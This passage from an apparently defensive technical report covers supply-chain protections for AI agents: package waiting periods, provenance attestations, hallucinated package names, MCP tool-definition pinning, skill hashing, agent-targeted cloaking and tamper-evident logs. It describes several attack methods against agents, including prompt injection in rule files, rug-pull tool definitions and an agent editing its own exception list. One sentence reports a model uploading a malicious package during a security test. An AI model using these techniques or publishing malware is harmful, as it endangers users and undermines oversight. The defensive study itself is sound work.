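Of the 4,516 repositories that use the rule, 994 list semver 6.3.1 as an exception, which is reasonable for one version that somebody has examined. Another 290 repositories exempt whole packages. Anyone who had exempted all of axios after a false alarm over 0.30.3 would also have let in the attacker's 0.30.4. A coding agent that meets the error may be able to edit the list of exceptions itself, so developers would be wise to let only people edit that file.

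Maintainers can prevent the problem by publishing every release through the same workflow. On 29 April 2026 the uuid project released a security fix for three older series, one by hand and two through its trusted publisher. pnpm blocked only the manual release. The project released that fix again through the workflow on 4 May, and pnpm accepted it.

### What TanStack's attestations got right

TanStack publishes popular JavaScript libraries. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages. The malware ran during installation, searched the computer for passwords and access keys, and tried to spread to any other packages the victim maintained.

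The attacker published to npm without stealing an npm password or token. TanStack's Tanner Linsley explains, in an account that traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, that an outsider's proposed change had left malicious files in a cache that the release workflow reused. When maintainers merged two unrelated changes that evening, the workflow ran the malicious files, which took its temporary credential and used it to publish directly to npm.

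The malicious npm packages carried valid provenance, which CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls the first documented case of this. The registry had accepted the uploads under TanStack's own trusted-publisher registration, which named its router repository, the release workflow and the main branch. Those details correctly identified where the uploads came from, and nobody had altered the workflow file.

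The certificate shows that a program inside the workflow requested it, but not which one. PyPI's security model describes this kind of evidence as "a proof of access to that identity while the package was built". The malware had that access. An installer that expected TanStack's repository and release workflow would have found both. pnpm's rule would not have flagged the malicious versions either, because their rank had not dropped. In Santos-Grueiro's collection of advisories, attackers had published 119 malicious versions of 46 packages through the projects' own trusted publishers, and the rule flagged none of them. Most of those versions were very probably TanStack's.

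The failed workflow runs could have exposed the attack. The malicious code broke the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, and both runs failed a few seconds after the packages reached npm. GitHub's example of a provenance statement includes the number of the workflow run. An installer could have used that number to look up the run and refused the release because the run had failed. Linsley suggests a similar check for releases that come from an unexpected step in the workflow. But Linsley also considers the broken tests lucky, since a more careful attacker would have left them working and might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

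An outside researcher had posted a full analysis by about 19:50. TanStack marked all 84 versions as ones to avoid, cleared the stored files and restructured the workflow the attackers had used to get in. It couldn't withdraw most of the packages, because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that others depend on. The malicious versions stayed available until npm's staff took them down. Linsley also complains that nobody reviews individual releases under trusted publishing. Once a project has registered a workflow, any code that runs in it can publish.

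Agents can also add packages to the registries they consult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a security test.

### The malicious module that Go preserved

BoltDB is a database module for Go, and 8,367 other packages depend on it. Its owners have archived it, so developers have reason to look for a maintained copy. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) describes a malicious copy whose path began with boltdb-go instead of boltdb. The copy worked as a database but also let an attacker run commands on the user's computer.

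By default, the go command downloads modules from a public mirror that Google runs. The mirror stored the malicious module in November 2021. The attacker then moved the version's tag on GitHub to harmless code. Developers who inspected the repository found nothing wrong, while the go command went on installing the stored version. The module was still on the mirror when Boychenko's company, Socket, reported it in February 2025.

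The mirror and the checksum database both worked as designed. Google (2023) explains that the mirror keeps serving its copy of an openly licensed module even if the author deletes the original, so that software that depends on it doesn't suddenly stop working. The database is meant to guarantee that a version never changes. An installer following the five steps above would have accepted the malicious code, because its hash matched the entry, and rejected the harmless code on GitHub, because that code had changed.

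Boychenko says the attack exploited the mirror's permanent storage, but doesn't call the storage a flaw. Valsorda says the weakness is in GitHub's web page, which doesn't show the verified source of a module version. Valsorda's reading seems better. If the mirror had followed the moved tag, an attacker could have published harmless code, waited for people to review it, and then replaced it with malicious code. Permanent storage prevents that, and it also kept the malicious code available for Socket to find.

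The remedy is to inspect the files that the go command downloads. Valsorda suggests adding a line to a coding agent's standing instructions so that it reads a dependency's source from those files and not from GitHub. If an agent had done this in 2022, the files it read would have included the backdoor, although the attacker had disguised the address the backdoor connected to.

Checking the name would also have helped. The database binds a path to code, so an agent that starts with the wrong path gets a valid proof for the wrong module. If a user asks for BoltDB, the agent has to get the exact path from the user or the project's own documentation, because both spellings have genuine entries.

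## Requiring a package version to have been public for some days

TanStack's malicious versions had valid attestations, but an outside researcher exposed them within about half an hour. An installer that refused versions less than a day old would probably never have installed them. Many package managers, the programs that choose and install a project's packages, now offer such a waiting period, often called a cooldown. It is the most literal prior-existence check in wide use, since it only checks whether a version was published long enough ago.

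### From a publication time to a decision

The installer subtracts the waiting period from the current time to get a cutoff, and holds back any version the registry published after it. JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, a help page for users of a package server, shows an example with a one-day wait. In it, pnpm refused a version that was about two and a half minutes old, because the version was published at 10:01:31 on 24 May 2026 and the cutoff was 10:04:06 on 23 May.

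A package version that has been public for longer than the conversation has lasted must have existed before the conversation began. Requiring more days than that gives other people time to find something wrong with the version.

Some tools also accept a fixed date. An agent's software could set that date to the start of the conversation, which would enforce the time condition exactly but leave no time for scrutiny. Andrew Nesbitt, who has compared these settings across package managers, explains that a fixed date is mainly meant to let someone repeat an installation six months later and get the same versions.

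If the newest version is too young, the installer can normally choose an older one that the project allows. Tools differ in what they do when there isn't one. Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, announced a default wait of one day but left strict mode off. The release notes for pnpm 11.1.3 describe the two modes:

- **Loose mode** installs the young version anyway, adds it to the project's list of exceptions and prints a message. This is the default.
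- **Strict mode** shows a person at a terminal all the young versions and asks once for approval. On a build server, where nobody can answer, it stops the installation. It turns on automatically when somebody sets a waiting period explicitly.

An agent needs strict mode. Suppose it finds a web page with instructions to install a package that an attacker first published ten minutes ago. The package has no older version, so loose mode installs it. Loose mode, the default, therefore protects existing projects against bad updates, but doesn't protect an agent against a new package made to target it.

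The rule also has to cover indirect dependencies, the packages that a project's own packages require. In the March 2026 attack on axios, the malware came from a dependency that the attacker's versions added. pnpm and Ruby's Bundler apply the wait to both direct and indirect dependencies. Bundler exempts versions already in a project's lock file, but pnpm now checks those too, because another tool with a weaker rule may have written the file.

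Checking the age of every package can make builds fail. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes a build that failed because a version of caniuse-lite, a package of data about web browsers, was less than four and a half hours old. The project used the package only indirectly, and its maintainers publish a new version almost every day.

### Whose date counts

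The date usually comes from the registry, which records when it received each upload. Someone who steals a maintainer's password can publish a version but can't change that record. npm has provided upload times for years, and PyPI added them to its package index in 2022. Nesbitt finds that the languages whose registries already had these times got waiting periods first. The compact index that Bundler normally reads has no dates, so Bundler has to get them from another part of RubyGems.

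Code that comes straight from Git has at least two possible dates, the commit date and the release date, which can be months apart. For GitHub Actions, the reusable steps in build workflows, Dependabot counts from the date of the tagged commit. A version committed 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day wait. The commit date also comes from the author's computer, so no independent party confirms it.

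A transparency log could supply a better date. Go has no waiting period yet, only an open proposal for one, but an installer could enforce a wait by checking new versions against a week-old checkpoint of the checksum database. For npm packages, the provenance entries in Sigstore's log could serve the same purpose, but about half of the popular packages don't have any.

### Who uses waiting periods

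The earliest waiting periods had little to do with attacks. Renovate, a tool that proposes updates to a project's dependencies, introduced one in 2019 because npm let authors withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break the builds of anyone who had adopted it at once. Installers added theirs for security, most of them within six months:

| Tool | Language | Waiting period available from |
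|---|---|---|
| pnpm 10.16 | JavaScript | September 2025 |
| Yarn 4.10 | JavaScript | September 2025 |
| Bun 1.3 | JavaScript | October 2025 |
| uv 0.9.17 | Python | December 2025 (fixed dates earlier) |
| pip 26.0 | Python | January 2026 (fixed dates only until April) |
| npm 11.10 | JavaScript | February 2026 |
| Bundler 4.0.13 | Ruby | June 2026 |

pnpm's one-day default arrived with version 11 on 28 April 2026. npm 12 followed in July with its own waiting period still off by default, as Stéphane Robert points out. Rust's Cargo has an experimental version. Nesbitt found no discussion of the idea at all for Maven or Gradle, the main tools for Java.

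Since July 2025, projects have been able to set Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates, to wait before proposing a newly released version. It now waits three days by default, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

Before that default, few projects had turned the option on. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular, active projects that used Dependabot. Between July 2025 and the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9.2%) adopted a waiting period. Adoption rose fastest in March and April, perhaps partly because of the axios attack on 31 March. No project dropped the waiting period permanently, though three belonging to Homebrew, a package manager for the Mac, removed it while investigating a fault and later restored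 it.

The researchers could identify a motive for 92 of the adoptions, and 83 of those involved security. In 43 cases the project was responding to a warning from a program that checks configuration files, such as zizmor. Of the 244 general delays projects set, 157 were seven days. Zizmor flags anything shorter, which probably explains some of the popularity of seven days. Tanaka and colleagues caution that this popularity isn't evidence that seven days is the best length.

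A wait set in Dependabot doesn't affect packages that a developer or an agent installs directly. A wait in a project's settings is easy to bypass by accident. Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* gives the example of a single `pip install` run outside the project, which ignores those settings. An agent does this when it installs a package for a quick script in an empty folder, so anyone relying on a waiting period to protect an agent should set it for the whole user account or machine.

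### How many attacks a wait would have stopped

Santos-Grueiro tested waiting periods on the same 12 attacks and 41 malicious releases used to test pnpm's rule against weaker evidence. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have blocked 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have blocked 40. The remaining release has no known removal time, but the others were all removed within 2.5 days, so Dependabot's three-day wait would have blocked as many as a seven-day wait. The code editor VS Code waits two hours before automatically updating extensions, which is less than the median time these releases stayed online.

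The evidence rule flagged all five releases that a one-day wait would have let through, so the two rules together would have stopped every release in the set. Some projects cancel most of this benefit by mistake. pnpm lets projects skip the evidence check for releases above a chosen age. Of the 588 repositories that set both this age and a waiting period, 157 made the age no longer than the wait, so any release old enough to install also skips the check.

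Santos-Grueiro had exact removal times for 17 releases, upper limits for 20, and inferred times for three. The releases with upper limits may have been removed sooner, so the one-day wait could have done slightly better than 36.

The choice of incidents probably makes waiting look better than it is. Santos-Grueiro collected them from public write-ups and included an attack only if a source named the malicious versions and blamed stolen credentials. This excludes attacks that nobody noticed and slow attacks by trusted maintainers. Most of the packages were popular, so many people could spot trouble. The attackers also had little reason to plan for waiting periods, because most of the attacks happened before installers offered them.

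Santos-Grueiro's wider count of npm malware, which covers 4,229 malicious versions of established packages, is less favourable to waiting. GitHub had published an advisory, a public notice of the problem, within a day for 76% of these versions, within a week for 83% and within 30 days for 90%. Advisories often appear after npm has already removed the version, so a wait would have stopped somewhat more than these percentages suggest. But the count leaves out undetected malware.

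Other reviews of well-known attacks reach similar conclusions. Nesbitt reports that William Woodruff, an early advocate of waiting periods, examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that a wait could have filtered out most of them, but it gives no exact number. These reviews are unlikely to be independent evidence because they all draw on the same few famous cases.

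### Delayed fixes

A waiting period also delays good releases, including those that fix security flaws. Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, calls this the one counter-argument, since attackers can exploit the flaws in the meantime. The wait can also make an installer pick the worse of two recent versions. If a project released a version with a serious bug eight days ago and a corrected version two days later, an installer with a seven-day wait picks the one with the bug. The developers of Dart's package manager are discussing whether to skip a version that was quickly followed by another.

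Tools usually exempt security fixes from the wait. Dependabot proposes them at once and sets pnpm and Yarn to ignore the project's own waiting period. pnpm's command for repairing known flaws adds the corrected versions to the list of exceptions. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait when the version in use has an advisory against it. These exemptions all depend on a published advisory, so a fix that a maintainer releases without one still has to wait.

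People can also make exceptions by hand. codenote's *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* describes how a team with a one-day wait exempted React, a popular library for building web pages, and three related packages to install an urgent fix. The exemption worked, but it also covers any malicious release of React until somebody removes it. Cargo's experimental design avoids this by having the user ask for one exact version, which the lock file then records.

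An agent shouldn't decide for itself that a release is urgent enough to skip the waiting period. An attacker's page can describe any version as a security fix, and the agent may have just read that page. Software can instead base the exemption on an advisory database that the attacker doesn't control.

### Relying on others to look first

Paterson objects mainly on moral grounds, arguing that waiting periods work by "free-riding on the pain and suffering of others", since the people who don't wait get hacked and raise the alarm. If everybody waited a week, there would be no early victims, and attacks that only victims notice would come to light a week later.

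But people and programs can inspect a package without using it. The researcher who exposed the TanStack attack was an outsider, and security companies run scanners on new releases. Paterson agrees that these scanners are getting good and that more time would help them. So if everybody waited, we would lose some but not all of the present protection. The size of the loss depends on what share of attacks are discovered only through their victims, which neither Santos-Grueiro nor GitHub measured.

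Paterson's alternative is an upload queue. The registry would accept a new version but hold it for a few days before letting anyone install it normally. During that time, scanners and volunteers could examine it, and the registry could notify the package's maintainers. That notice would be especially useful if someone had stolen credentials, because the real maintainers would know at once that they hadn't released anything. A queue would also protect agents running one-off commands and people who had never heard of waiting periods.

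Debian, a version of Linux, already works somewhat like this. New packages enter a branch called unstable and usually spend two to ten days there before moving to one called testing. On a smaller scale, gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, offers an address where new releases appear only after 48 hours. Urgent fixes would be difficult for a large registry, because its staff would have to decide which ones could skip the queue. Paterson suggests charging companies for faster review to help pay for this.

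### Attackers who wait

GitHub acknowledges that its three-day default does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or a compromised build system. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* calls age a weak stand-in for trust. Sonatype sells a product that inspects releases instead of relying on their age, but two well-known attacks support the paper's argument.

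In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, handed it over to a volunteer who had offered to help. The new maintainer added a small dependency, and a later version of that dependency contained code to steal from one Bitcoin wallet app. The code did nothing in any other program, so most users had no reason to suspect it. The malicious version was on npm for about six weeks before anyone reported it.

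Tanaka and colleagues describe the attack on xz, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include, as the result of a long campaign to win the maintainer's trust. The first release with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024. The engineer Andres Freund exposed the backdoor on 29 March, 34 days later, after noticing that remote logins had become slightly slower. By then it had passed Debian's short delay and reached the testing version, though not the stable version that most servers run. It would also have outlasted the 21-day wait that the security company Snyk applies to automatic upgrades, the longest default in Nesbitt's survey.

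A waiting period makes quick attacks much harder but leaves slow, laborious ones about as effective as before. An attacker who publishes a release with a stolen password has to hope the real maintainers don't notice it for a week. Someone who has become a maintainer can publish openly and expect nobody to question where the release came from, but may first have to do months or years of useful work.

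### Names prepared in advance

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, so an attacker can also register one of these names and wait for a model to recommend it again. In a 2025 paper, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were to invented names. The models invented 205,474 different names in all.

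Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test in April 2026 with five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package references, and DeepSeek's open model was no longer worse than the rest. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package could reach the users of several companies.

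These models answered without looking anything up. An agent that checks the registry first will find that an invented name isn't there, and installing it will fail. But once somebody has registered the name, both the lookup and the installation succeed.

Such registrations are uncommon. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (1.1%) had an owner about six months later. At least one of those packages contained malware, but Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of them, and some people register names to keep them from attackers. The list of shared names had been public by accident for most of that time, yet people registered those names no more often than the unpublished ones, though the comparison was small and could have detected only a large increase, to about one name in ten. More worryingly, the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed the packages.

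Planted text can also steer coding agents towards invented package names, as *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes.

Abandoned packages are a related danger because they keep their users and reputation, and somebody else may take them over by offering to help, as happened with event-stream. An expired domain in a maintainer's email address is a known warning sign, because whoever registers the domain may be able to receive the maintainer's mail.

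In all these cases, it matters whether the installer looks at the age of the name or the age of the version:

| Name | Version | Typical attack | Effect of a strict seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years old | An hour old | A thief publishes from a maintainer's account | Holds it back |
| An hour old | An hour old | Somebody makes a package for this conversation | Holds it back |
| A month old | A month old | Somebody registers an invented name in advance | Lets it through |
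| Years old | A month old | A new owner takes over an abandoned package | Lets it through |

An agent's installer could sensibly check the age of both the version and the package name, with a wait of a few days for new versions and several months for new names, unless the user approves the package. Checking only the name would have let through the malicious versions of axios, a package that had existed for years, while checking only the version would let through a package whose name was registered ten days ago. The longer wait for new names would rarely delay security fixes, which nearly always arrive as new versions of packages that people already use, but it would delay packages that are genuinely new.

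Neither threshold helps with an abandoned package once the new owner's first version is old enough to pass. A change of publisher is a better warning sign, but legitimate projects change accounts too. In three samples covering 815 packages across five registries, Santos-Grueiro found 131 switches to a new account that could not be identified as routine with a simple rule.

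## Checking instructions, skills and tool descriptions

A package version has a name, a number and a hash, and everyone who installs it should get the same files. Most of the instructions an agent reads aren't like that, because somebody wrote them for one occasion. Only a few kinds stay the same from one use to the next, so that software can compare them exactly with a record:

- the description of a tool, which tells the model what the tool does and how to use it
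- a skill, which is a folder of written procedures, sometimes with scripts, that an agent opens when a task calls for it
- the agent settings in a code repository, which tell a coding agent how to work on that project

Everything else is free text, such as a chat message, an email or a paragraph on a web page.

### Why free text resists the check

An agent that ignored every unrecorded instruction would be useless for most office work, because genuine requests are often new. If a user types "move my dentist appointment to Thursday", no record contains that request. Software could exempt the user's own messages and check only text from elsewhere, but the agent would still ignore a colleague's email asking for last month's sales figures, which is just as new.

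Rewording also defeats exact comparison, because replacing "send" with "forward" produces an unrelated hash. Software could compare meanings instead, but it would need a model to do so, and an attacker could write text to mislead that model.

Old text isn't safe either, since many of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues studied already contained an injection a year earlier. Checking whether free text existed before the agent met it would therefore block most honest requests and still let many hostile ones through.

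Instructions have no widely used public record like certificate logs or package registries. Web archives come closest, but they show only that a page contained certain text on a certain date.

### Pinning a tool description

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 as a standard way to connect agents to outside tools, such as databases and calendars. A program called an MCP server offers the tools and sends the agent's software a definition of each one, which includes a name, a description and a schema for the permitted inputs. The software passes the definition to the model, so a description can contain an injection, like any other text the model reads.

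A server can send a harmless tool definition for the user to approve and a different one later. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, attributes the problem to the lack of any cryptographic integrity check on definitions and notes that current client software doesn't alert users when a definition changes.

The software can protect the user's approval by pinning the definition:

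1. When the user approves the tool, the software takes the whole definition, puts its fields in a fixed order and hashes the result. Without the fixed order, the same definition could produce two different hashes.
2. It stores the hash along with the server's identity.
3. Whenever the server sends its definitions again, the software hashes them before the model sees them.
4. If a hash matches, the software passes the definition on. If a hash differs, or a tool appears that nobody has approved, it withholds the definition, shows the user what changed and waits.

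The hash has to cover everything the model can see. ai-tool-guard's *mcp drift detection*, the documentation of a JavaScript library, describes a fingerprint of a tool's name and schema, which would stay the same if a description outside the schema changed. The README of a small test project on Glama, a directory site, reports the opposite mistake. Hashing only the description, as displayed in the approval dialog, caught one of eight changes, while hashing the complete definition caught seven. None of the 20 hashing rules in the test caught the eighth. Most of the changes that the description-only hash missed had no effect on the two companies' models in the test, so the gap may be less dangerous than it sounds. The test was informal, but hashing the complete definition takes almost no extra work.

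A definition can also depend on text stored elsewhere. Since July 2026, MCP tools have been able to use the full version of a common schema language, which lets a schema refer to another document by its web address. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, advises software not to fetch such documents automatically. Pinning is another reason to follow this advice, because the document's owner could change the text without changing the definition's hash.

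Checking only when the agent connects to the server would miss later changes. *Tool Definition Pinning*, the documentation of an open-source adapter, mainly covers definitions that change mid-session. It recommends separate controls for the first set of definitions, because pinning also preserves descriptions that were malicious from the start. *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)* proposes building protection against both dangers into MCP itself.

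A pin is a private record, and a match shows only that the definition existed when this user approved it. Other people may never have seen that definition, whereas an old package version has at least been public long enough for strangers to examine it.

### When the tool changes and its description doesn't

A server's owner can change what a tool does without editing its definition. An impostor can also copy a trusted tool's description word for word, so a hash of the description will match. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, re-tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools stopped giving their recorded responses, although their version numbers had not changed. Three of the seven changed after the researchers reinstalled the same version, perhaps because a dependency had changed. The study doesn't suggest that any of these changes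 was malicious.

The proposed remedy is to record a tool's behaviour as well as its description. When somebody approves a tool, the software sends it a set of test inputs and stores the answers, leaving out details such as timestamps that change every time. Before using the tool later, the software repeats a secret random selection of the tests and refuses the tool if the answers differ too much from the stored ones.

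The same method can pick out the real tool among impostors. Let γ be the smallest gap between an impostor and the real tool in their average distance from the stored answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. With N candidates and an acceptable error rate δ, it is enough to run more than

(2/γ²) × ln(2N/δ)

tests on each candidate. For γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that means 48 tests with nine candidates and 66 with ninety. Extra impostors therefore add few tests per candidate, but halving γ quadruples the number.

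Testing exposes an altered tool only if the tests reach the changed behaviour. In one experiment with ten altered tools, 64 random tests always exposed eight of them. The other two always passed because they answered every stored test correctly. When Chen and colleagues added the check to a working agent, the number of tasks contaminated by altered tools fell from 15 to 9 out of 16. A tool that answers correctly while secretly copying the user's messages to somebody else would also pass. Tools that act on the world are awkward to test, since testing an email tool might send an email.

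Chen and colleagues cite disclosures of rug pulls and stolen message histories in deployed servers, but nobody seems to have counted how often approved tools become malicious.

### What the MCP registry keeps

The official MCP registry lists servers and their published versions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the full registry of 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in August 2026. None of the records contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. An agent's software therefore can't use the registry to check whether a tool description existed before the conversation. Kraishan describes signing, provenance attestation and automated malware review as largely absent from the ecosystem.

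The registry provides some evidence about who published a server, because each server's name begins with a GitHub account or a verified domain (Bharti 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*). About 73% of the version records also name a package, so an installer can apply the checks from the previous two sections to the server's code. About 36% list a remote address, where the server runs on somebody else's computer and its owner can replace the code without publishing anything.

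Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Just over half had changed their description, packages or address, and 40.6% had changed the meaning or destination of an entry while its identifiers stayed the same. In 370 cases (4.2%), the remote address had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the agent's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared, so a review at installation can be out of date the same day.

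Bharti's figures appear to show less change. He hashed the registry's entries 120 times between the end of April and the end of July 2026, and three quarters of the servers never changed. Just 5% of the servers accounted for 61% of the changes. The two studies differ mostly in what they count. Kraishan's half covers only servers with several versions, and equals about a fifth of all servers in the registry.

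Bharti also measured the short description in each entry, which the registry limits to 100 characters, and found that only 3.3% changed within 30 days. If full tool definitions changed at the same rate, which nobody has established, a user with 20 servers would see a pinning alert about every six weeks. That is infrequent enough for people to read the alerts, though nearly all would be harmless. Kraishan's scanner found no openly malicious tool descriptions in the code of 14,353 servers, but it would have missed disguised ones. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined four other registries and found one to nine servers in each with suspicious tool metadata, including a project built for teaching.

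Safety reviews of a server also need to include a hash of the reviewed text. Bharti's scanner stored 18,543 verdicts on registry descriptions, and 747 applied to text that was no longer published. About half of those were out of date from the start, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. Bharti now ties each verdict to the hash of the scanned text and marks the verdict as stale when the hash changes. Across the whole registry, about 39 descriptions a day need to be reviewed again.

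Kraishan recommends that the registry keep versions of tool definitions and ask users to consent again when a server moves to a new host. Until the registry does this, an agent's software can pin the host and the package hash. A long waiting period would be hard to apply to remote servers, because many don't last. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites an audit in which 41.6% of confirmed internet-facing servers had disappeared within three days.

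### Skills and repository settings

Skills are easier to pin than remote tools because the agent's software usually keeps a copy of the files. The hash should cover the whole folder, including any scripts. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) points out that an agent chooses a skill from its summary, without seeing the procedure it will follow. A hash of the summary alone would therefore miss changes to the procedure or the scripts.

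Public collections of skills already use version numbers. All 163 skills in the library that *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes have one, and all but four name an author. But the library's maintainers warn that the numbers record declared compatibility, not how carefully anyone reviewed a skill. A version number is also only text in a file, so without a hash or a log, the skill's author can change the skill and keep the number.

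How a skill changes depends on how people install it. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that refreshes this library's skills every day but keeps skills from other publishers at the version the user chose. The daily refresh delivers corrections quickly, but would deliver a malicious change just as quickly. A skill copied into a user's own project often stays unchanged. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that 53% of adopted skills receive no updates afterwards. Their hashes would rarely set off an alert, but their users may miss security fixes.

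Researchers have proposed stricter arrangements. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that a skill can't change during a session. If the agent tries to edit one, a person must decide whether to allow it, and a log records the decision with the skill's hashes from before and after. Somebody must then verify the new version before the next session. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes recording, for each run, which skills were available and which the agent used, with their versions and sources. *SkillWiki* (2026) presents a system that keeps each skill's history and lets users inspect it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes a danger already known from packages, that somebody takes over an abandoned repository and inherits its users.

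These are proposals and research systems. No one seems to have published a count of the public skills that are signed or appear in a transparency log, and the number may well be close to zero.

A repository's agent settings are easier to check, because Git, the usual tool for storing code, already identifies every saved state by a hash. The difficulty is deciding which state to trust. An agent that reviews an outsider's proposed change may load the outsider's version of the settings along with the code. The agent's software can avoid this by loading settings only from the branch the project's maintainers have approved, and by rejecting any later edit, including the agent's own, that a person has not reviewed.

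### Pages that differ for AI visitors

A site can change a page over time, and it can also serve different text to different visitors at the same moment, which is called cloaking. Ayush Paul's test site used cloaking on Claude.

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) measures what sites serve to agents. Earlier studies examined the rules that sites publish for AI crawlers, whether the crawlers obey them, and how sites respond to visitors that identify themselves as AIs. The new study uses the term "substitution" for cloaking in which a site serves the agent a different page, with other text, items, prices or regional settings.

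Some sites have honest reasons to show agents different content from what people see. Several proposals would let sites offer agents a plainer version of a page or charge for access, and some security researchers recommend cloaking as a defence against hostile agents. So even an exact count of the differences wouldn't show how many were attacks.

A record of addresses can't detect cloaking, since the address is the same for every visitor. A record of page hashes might, but it would also flag every page with a new advertisement or headline. And it would miss the cloaking if the crawler that built the record identified itself as an AI and the site served it the version meant for agents, because the hashes would then match.

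An agent's software could fetch the page a second time as an ordinary browser and compare the main text. This would produce false alarms too, because pages vary with the visitor's region and profile. It would be more reliable for the agent to read the same stored copy that a scanner has examined. The site then cannot change what the agent reads after the scan, although the scanner still has to recognise any injection in the text. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode already reads stored copies, for a different reason.

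### Logs of what reached the agent

If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, an investigator will want to know what the agent had just read, whether a person approved the email, and whether anyone has altered the records since. Three systems from 2026 keep logs for this purpose. Zhang's *Right to History* describes the first, PunkGo. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) and *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describe the other two. All three systems use Merkle trees to make later changes to the logs detectable.

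| | PunkGo | Agent Flight Recorder | NovaFabric |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Who acted, on what, and hashes of each command's input and output | Eight fields per action, including hashes of the sources the agent read and the skills it had loaded | Model calls, tool calls, network traffic and other events, in one package per run |
| How the record can be wrong from the start | The agent misreports what it did | An action bypasses the recorder, or an attacker controls the computer | The recorder loses events, or the holder of the signing key signs a false record |
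| Tampering detected in tests | A changed entry | Changed, deleted and reordered entries, and a second version of the log | A changed field, a missing seal and an altered timestamp |
| Measured cost | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action | About 0.05 milliseconds and 512 bytes per action | 76 kilobytes per run, with any slowdown too small to separate from normal variation |

The agent runs its own commands and reports the results to PunkGo, which checks only that the report has the right form. Someone with full control of the computer can also rewrite the whole log, unless a copy of its root hash exists elsewhere. For prompt injection, a more important gap is that PunkGo doesn't log refused actions. In one of Zhang's tests, the agent attempted 20 actions, and the five that exceeded its permissions left no entry. Those attempts could be an investigator's first sign that something had misled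 the agent. Zhang suggests recording them as an optional extension.

Agent Flight Recorder is the most useful of the three for tracing an instruction, because it stores each action with hashes of the documents the agent had retrieved. If one document turns out to be malicious, an investigator can search for every action that followed it. In a simulated attack, a plain text search for the safety check on a harmful action returned 79 results, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant one. The researchers wrote both the simulated attack and the searches, and their only data from real agents was 38 events, which they used to measure speed.

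The system publishes a hash to a public blockchain after every 100 events to prevent a company from rewriting its own log. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on an inexpensive network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. An attacker who takes control of the computer may add false entries, but can't alter entries already covered by a published hash without detection.

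NovaFabric's evaluation shows how a log can fail without anyone tampering with it. An early version lost every network, file and human-approval event while appearing to work normally. After repairs, it recorded all 130 model calls and all 430 MCP tool calls that the test scenarios expected. But on average it captured only 65% of the kinds of evidence the scenarios called for, partly because it couldn't record some of them. A second report by Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), also titled *NovaFabric*, explains that by default an error in the recorder doesn't stop the agent. This is convenient for users, but an attacker who can cause such errors may be able to act unrecorded. The report also describes many changes made since the tests, which nobody has repeated on the new version.

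It helps if the agent doesn't write its own log. Brueckner and colleagues describe a research assistant that builds the log by watching the agent, which has no tool for writing to the log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili mentions a proposal called Notarized Agents, in which the outside services an agent contacts sign receipts for the requests they receive. The agent's owner could then compare the receipts with the log.

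None of these logs shows that an instruction is legitimate or that it existed before it was first logged. If an agent reads a malicious page at 10:04, a perfect log proves that the text reached the agent at 10:04, but not that the page existed at 9:00. The entry for the injected text is as valid as the entry for the user's own request. An older entry can show that the same skill file reached the agent a month ago, which is evidence of age, but the attacker may have sent that earlier copy, as with the ZombieAgent emails.

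## Looking up an entry without revealing which one

Most of the checks described so far involve asking someone else whether an item is on a record, and the question can leak private information. This is a problem for an agent on the user's own computer that consults another company's index, but not for ChatGPT's link check, because OpenAI runs both the agent and the index.

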